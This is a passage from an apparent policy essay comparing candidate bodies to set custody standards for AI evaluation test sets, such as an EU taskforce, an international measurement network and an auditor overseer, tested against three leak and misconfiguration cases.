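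Either the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum could set the standard. The Panel's members must be independent of AI companies, while the Forum can include experts from industry. The European Committee for Standardisation has a permanent seat on the Forum and cooperates with ISO, so a European rule might become an international one. The Panel seems the better choice for a custody standard, because developers could give evidence without voting on rules meant to protect tests from them.

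The taskforce would publish updated standards regularly, for example every 12 months or after an alert. It would approve and periodically review third-party evaluators, and audit the methods and results of tests. Its standards would have four aims:

- Internal validity means that a result is true of the test itself and not a product of bad method.
- External validity means that the result says something about real use.
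- Reproducibility means that others can repeat the test and get a consistent result.
- Portability means that different organisations can run it on their own systems.

Paskov and colleagues' aims require a custody standard, though they don't propose one. For internal validity, they want assurance that developers haven't used the test data to build their systems. For reproducibility, they recommend "secure release" of test data and code, which would create more copies. The taskforce would soon have to decide who could receive those copies and how to store them.

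Its great advantage would be its connection to a regulator. The paper argues that standards have more legitimacy and effect when the institution issuing them can require compliance. It also predicts some influence abroad, citing estimates that the EU has between 15% and 22% of the AI market. A developer might find it easier to handle evaluators' questions the European way everywhere than to keep a second system for the rest of the world.

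The paper acknowledges several risks. The taskforce might be unable to match industry salaries, and EU procedures might slow it down. Extra paperwork could deter new evaluators when skilled people are already scarce. A standard could also create a false sense of security. The description of the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly built system might "do more to protect AI companies than people".

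Paskov and colleagues suggest competitive salaries to address the pay problem, and letting the taskforce design its own procedures to reduce delay. A yearly update would still be too slow after a summer like that of 2026, so the provision for alerts is important. The friction is harder to remove, but shared testing infrastructure, one of the paper's alternatives to the taskforce, might help if it included secure storage. A small university team could then store its questions on an approved server instead of paying to build one.

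The taskforce would have the most authority over tests that the AI Act requires. A Canadian university that never sent its questions to Europe, for example, could ignore it.

### An international network

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network began in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and now focuses on the science of measurement. UK AISI expects evaluations to be easier to compare if leading institutes agree on good practice. Agreeing on hazard grades would similarly mean that a file given the top grade in Canada would get the same treatment in the UK.

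Support for cooperation extends well beyond these ten. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries backed a statement calling for independent AI evaluations. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including several from Chinese universities and companies. China does not belong to the network, but their participation suggests that Chinese researchers might help write at least the less sensitive rules.

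The network's weakness is that its publications are only advisory. Bengio and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods aren't enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They also describe a gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those that organisations use. Another advisory document probably wouldn't close that gap.

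If the network's members agreed on grades and minimum controls, though, each could apply them at home through its own laws, grants and contracts. They would be slow to agree on anything detailed, so the network should stick to the few decisions that need to be the same everywhere.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee the organisations that audit AI developers. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work. It could fine an auditor or take away its accreditation, and a government would have final approval of the standards.

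A non-profit with government approval would combine some strengths of the other candidates. It can pay more than a government department and change its rules faster, and the approval gives it authority that an industry forum lacks. The paper mentions American precedents in securities trading and the electricity grid. To inspect an auditor, a second auditor could repeat its work with the same access. To check custody, an inspector could also pick 20 hazardous files and ask the auditor to show who had opened each one.

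The paper accepts that biosecurity tests need protection from others as well as the developer's staff, but it is mainly about audits of developers. The overseer would need a wider remit to cover universities and hosting platforms, which hold tests but don't audit anyone.

The way auditors are paid could undermine the scheme. Under the paper's proposal, auditors' pay would not depend on their findings, but an auditor may still worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. Some other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. They wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of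 2026, but CNBC reported in October that funding was still unsettled.

Several contributors to the paper work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more auditing. The overseer might also favour auditors, developers or one government. The paper's safeguards are varied funding, a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and power for several governments to appoint and remove board members. These safeguards are sensible, though governments could block one another's appointments.

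New laws take time, so the paper proposes relying at first on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. Private schemes may help. Desai describes one, offered jointly by the AICPA and an AI insurance company, AIUC, that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Neither part is specifically about evaluation sets, but quarterly testing is a useful model for checking anything an evaluator could misconfigure between annual audits.

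### Dividing the five decisions

The ratings below are judgements based on these arguments. No source supplies them, and the last two candidates are partly or wholly proposals.

| Candidate | Knows the hazard | Free from conflicts | Can enforce | Handles secrets | Revises quickly | Recognised abroad | Cheap for small evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' contracts | Fair | Poor | Good, except against the developer | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
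| Evaluator and industry forums | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| Formal standards bodies | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair |
| National governments | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| International network | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |
| EU taskforce | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Overseer of auditors | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |

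Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because quick revision doesn't make up for having no power to enforce. Governments have the strongest claim to set standards for the most dangerous material, but their rules are the hardest to share and the most expensive to follow. The forums can write practical controls quickly but can't make anyone follow them. These differences favour dividing the work.

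| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the material | Specialist panels appointed through the international network, with cleared government staff for the top grade | The same file needs the same grade everywhere |
| Write the controls | Evaluators, developers, regulators and security specialists together, with a standards body adopting the stable parts later | The people who use the rules know what works, and each side can object to rules that favour another |
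| Check compliance | Accredited assessors under an independent overseer | A custodian shouldn't certify itself |
| Grant access | The custodian for ordinary items, and an independent committee for hazardous ones | Most requests are harmless, and delays are costly |
| Investigate a loss | An authority in the country where the lost copy was | Only a public body can demand records from every kind of holder |

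This arrangement is an inference from the proposals, none of which recommends it as a whole. The forums and regulators could publish a first set of controls within months, and developers and evaluators could adopt it in their contracts. California or the EU could later refer to those controls in their rules. A standards body could take over parts of the set once they stop changing.

Giving five decisions to different owners can leave gaps between them, as joint responsibility did with Irregular's test environments. To avoid this, every hazardous test should have one named custodian-in-chief, normally the organisation that commissioned it. That organisation would keep the list of copies, send each custodian the current grade, and report any loss to the investigating authority, but it wouldn't need to make the rules.

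Small evaluators might also face more bureaucracy. A single assessment that every developer and government accepted would prevent most of this. Desai argues that requirements should match the risk and remain practical for smaller developers. The same principle should apply to evaluators, so a five-person organization with only harmless questions would not need an assessor until it received something dangerous.

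### Three cases

Specific cases make it easier to judge how well each candidate would have worked. Two of the three below happened in 2026, and the third is the imaginary virology set from the comparison of security regimes. The claims about what would have happened are inferences.

A Modal customer had left a CyberGym application open. No custody rule appears to have covered it, and CyberGym's creators didn't know who the customer was.

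A contract between OpenAI and an evaluator wouldn't have covered this copy. An industry forum could have reached the customer only if the customer was a member, and a formal standard would have applied only if the customer had adopted it. The EU taskforce and the overseer of auditors deal mainly with evaluators, and the customer may not have been one. A government could have investigated afterwards, but it probably wouldn't have found an obscure test application beforehand.

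Modal was best placed to act because it could identify its customer and switch off the application. The proposed division would therefore fail in this case unless the controls also covered hosting platforms. Those controls could require a platform to contact the customer within a day of a credible report about an open harness, and to disconnect the harness if nobody replied. This would still depend on someone making the report. Safer default settings in the benchmark's own software would have done more than any standard-setter.

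The test environments of Irregular, a contractor, had internet access by mistake. The rules for these environments came mainly from Irregular's separate agreements with developers, and each customer had to enforce its own agreement. After Anthropic found the fault, nobody was responsible for asking the other customers to check their runs.

Shared controls would have required Irregular to test the connection before each evaluation and to notify all affected customers. An accredited assessor could have checked compliance, and the overseer could have suspended Irregular's accreditation if it had failed to comply. Suspension would matter more to a supplier than a complaint from one client. An annual inspection might still have missed a wrong network setting. Quarterly technical tests would have been more likely to catch it, since three of Anthropic's incidents began in April and the company found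 them in July.

An EU taskforce could have withdrawn its approval of Irregular for tests under the AI Act, but perhaps not for the company's other work. Involving a national security agency would have been excessive for an ordinary configuration mistake. This case most strongly supports an overseer of auditors.

Only a chain of contracts connects the Dutch and Canadian virologists who write the biology set's 200 questions, the British institute that runs them and the American developer that receives them. If a copy leaked from the Canadian university, the British institute could complain but might have no contractual right to inspect the university's logs.

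Under the proposed division, a specialist panel would grade the questions before the authors exchanged the final set. All four countries could recognise the same grade because Canada, the UK and the US belong to the network, and the Netherlands belongs to the EU, which is also a member. Cleared staff would handle questions with the top grade, and an access committee would approve reviewers for those with the middle grade. The British institute would keep the list of copies because it had commissioned the test.

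After a leak, the Canadian authority would investigate the university and share its findings with the other three. Because each recipient's copy would be worded differently, the leaked text would show whether it was the university's copy. If the governments disagreed about a grade, the stricter grade could apply for 30 days while the panel decided. That would keep a dangerous file from circulating in the meantime, without letting one cautious government restrict it permanently.

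No existing body can do all this. The network has no grading panels, and its members would need domestic rules before they could demand records from a university or a developer. The British institute could do some of it by writing the same grade, controls and duty to report losses into all its contracts. It would still need a Canadian court if the university refused to cooperate, and its own government's help if the questions had reached a country outside the network.
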